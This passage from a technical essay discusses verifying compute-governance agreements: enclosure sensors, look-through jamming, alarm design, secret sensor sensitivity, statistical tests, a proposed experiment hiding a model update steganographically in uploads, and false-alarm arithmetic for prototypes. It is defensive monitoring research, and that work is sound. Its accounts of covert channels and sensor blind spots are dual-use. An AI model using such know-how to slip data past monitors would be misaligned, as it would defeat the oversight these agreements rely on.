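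Some measurements are easy to repeat. For example, MIRI suggests that an inspector could turn on a jammer inside an enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out. This would reveal a damaged door seal or a new gap around a cable, but not whether anyone had used the gap.

A long period without alarms is also hard to interpret. The prover may be complying or communicating below the sensors' threshold, or the sensors may have failed. In Cankaya's design, the sensors around the servers send the verifier an alarm when they detect a violation and nothing otherwise. They could instead send a fixed-length message at fixed times, whether or not they had detected anything, so that the verifier would soon notice a broken sensor. The IAEA regularly collects data on the condition of its equipment for the same reason. How to protect such messages from a hostile state is still an open question.

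#### Sensors with secret sensitivity

MIRI suggests telling the prover that the sensors have a sensitivity of more than 50 dB, without saying how much more. The uncertainty might discourage cheating, but it would also give the prover reason to worry about what the sensors can pick up. Cankaya wants both sides to be able to check that the sensors work as specified, and a thorough check could reveal their true sensitivity.

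The parties could agree on a guaranteed minimum sensitivity and base the limit on that alone. Any extra sensitivity would still act as a deterrent, but it would not justify a looser limit. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", which is another reason to leave it out of the calculation.

A third party could test the guarantee by transmitting signals of the agreed minimum strength at random times. If the sensors detected 300 out of 300, the verifier could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of such signals. The test would not show whether the sensors can detect weaker signals. It should include several frequencies and types of signal, since a sensor that reliably detects a steady tone may miss short bursts.

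### Limits that nobody can test yet

Customers can upload almost anything, so nobody can currently verify a limit of a few kilobits per second on covert ingress. For permitted uploads, the parties can only cap the total volume.

An experiment could show whether a stricter limit is realistic. A test team would hide a 140-megabyte model update in ordinary-looking images, video and text, and a gateway would re-encode or rephrase everything before passing it on. The team would then measure how much of the update survived, while customers judged whether the service was worse. If most of the hidden data survived even the heaviest rewriting that customers would accept, the parties should stop trying to limit covert ingress in uploads and rely on memory wipes and checks of the model instead.

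The lack of a full-scale prototype affects every other measurement. Cankaya and colleagues think a basic demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. They consider this representative of larger systems, which would use more of the same hardware. That is plausible for hashing packets, but a test this small could not show how 64 power cables interact or how often false alarms would occur across a whole building.

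The IAEA requires tests of complete systems even after it has tested each component. It also has its own staff or outside experts look for weaknesses before it authorises equipment for use. For AI, a cheap first step could be to demonstrate look-through jamming, which Cankaya considers an easy project for electrical engineers because it needs little more than ordinary antennas, sensors and circuit boards. The next step would be to equip one eight-rack unit, run it for real customers and let a prepared team attack it.

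Even a year-long trial of one unit would leave a large uncertainty about false alarms. Suppose that the sensors on its 64 power cables raised none. The verifier could then be 95% confident that the rate was below

3 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.047 false alarms per cable per year.

A whole building of 22,000 cables could therefore still have nearly three false alarms a day. To show that the building would have fewer than one a month, the trial would have to run about 5,600 cables, or 87 units, for a year without a false alarm.
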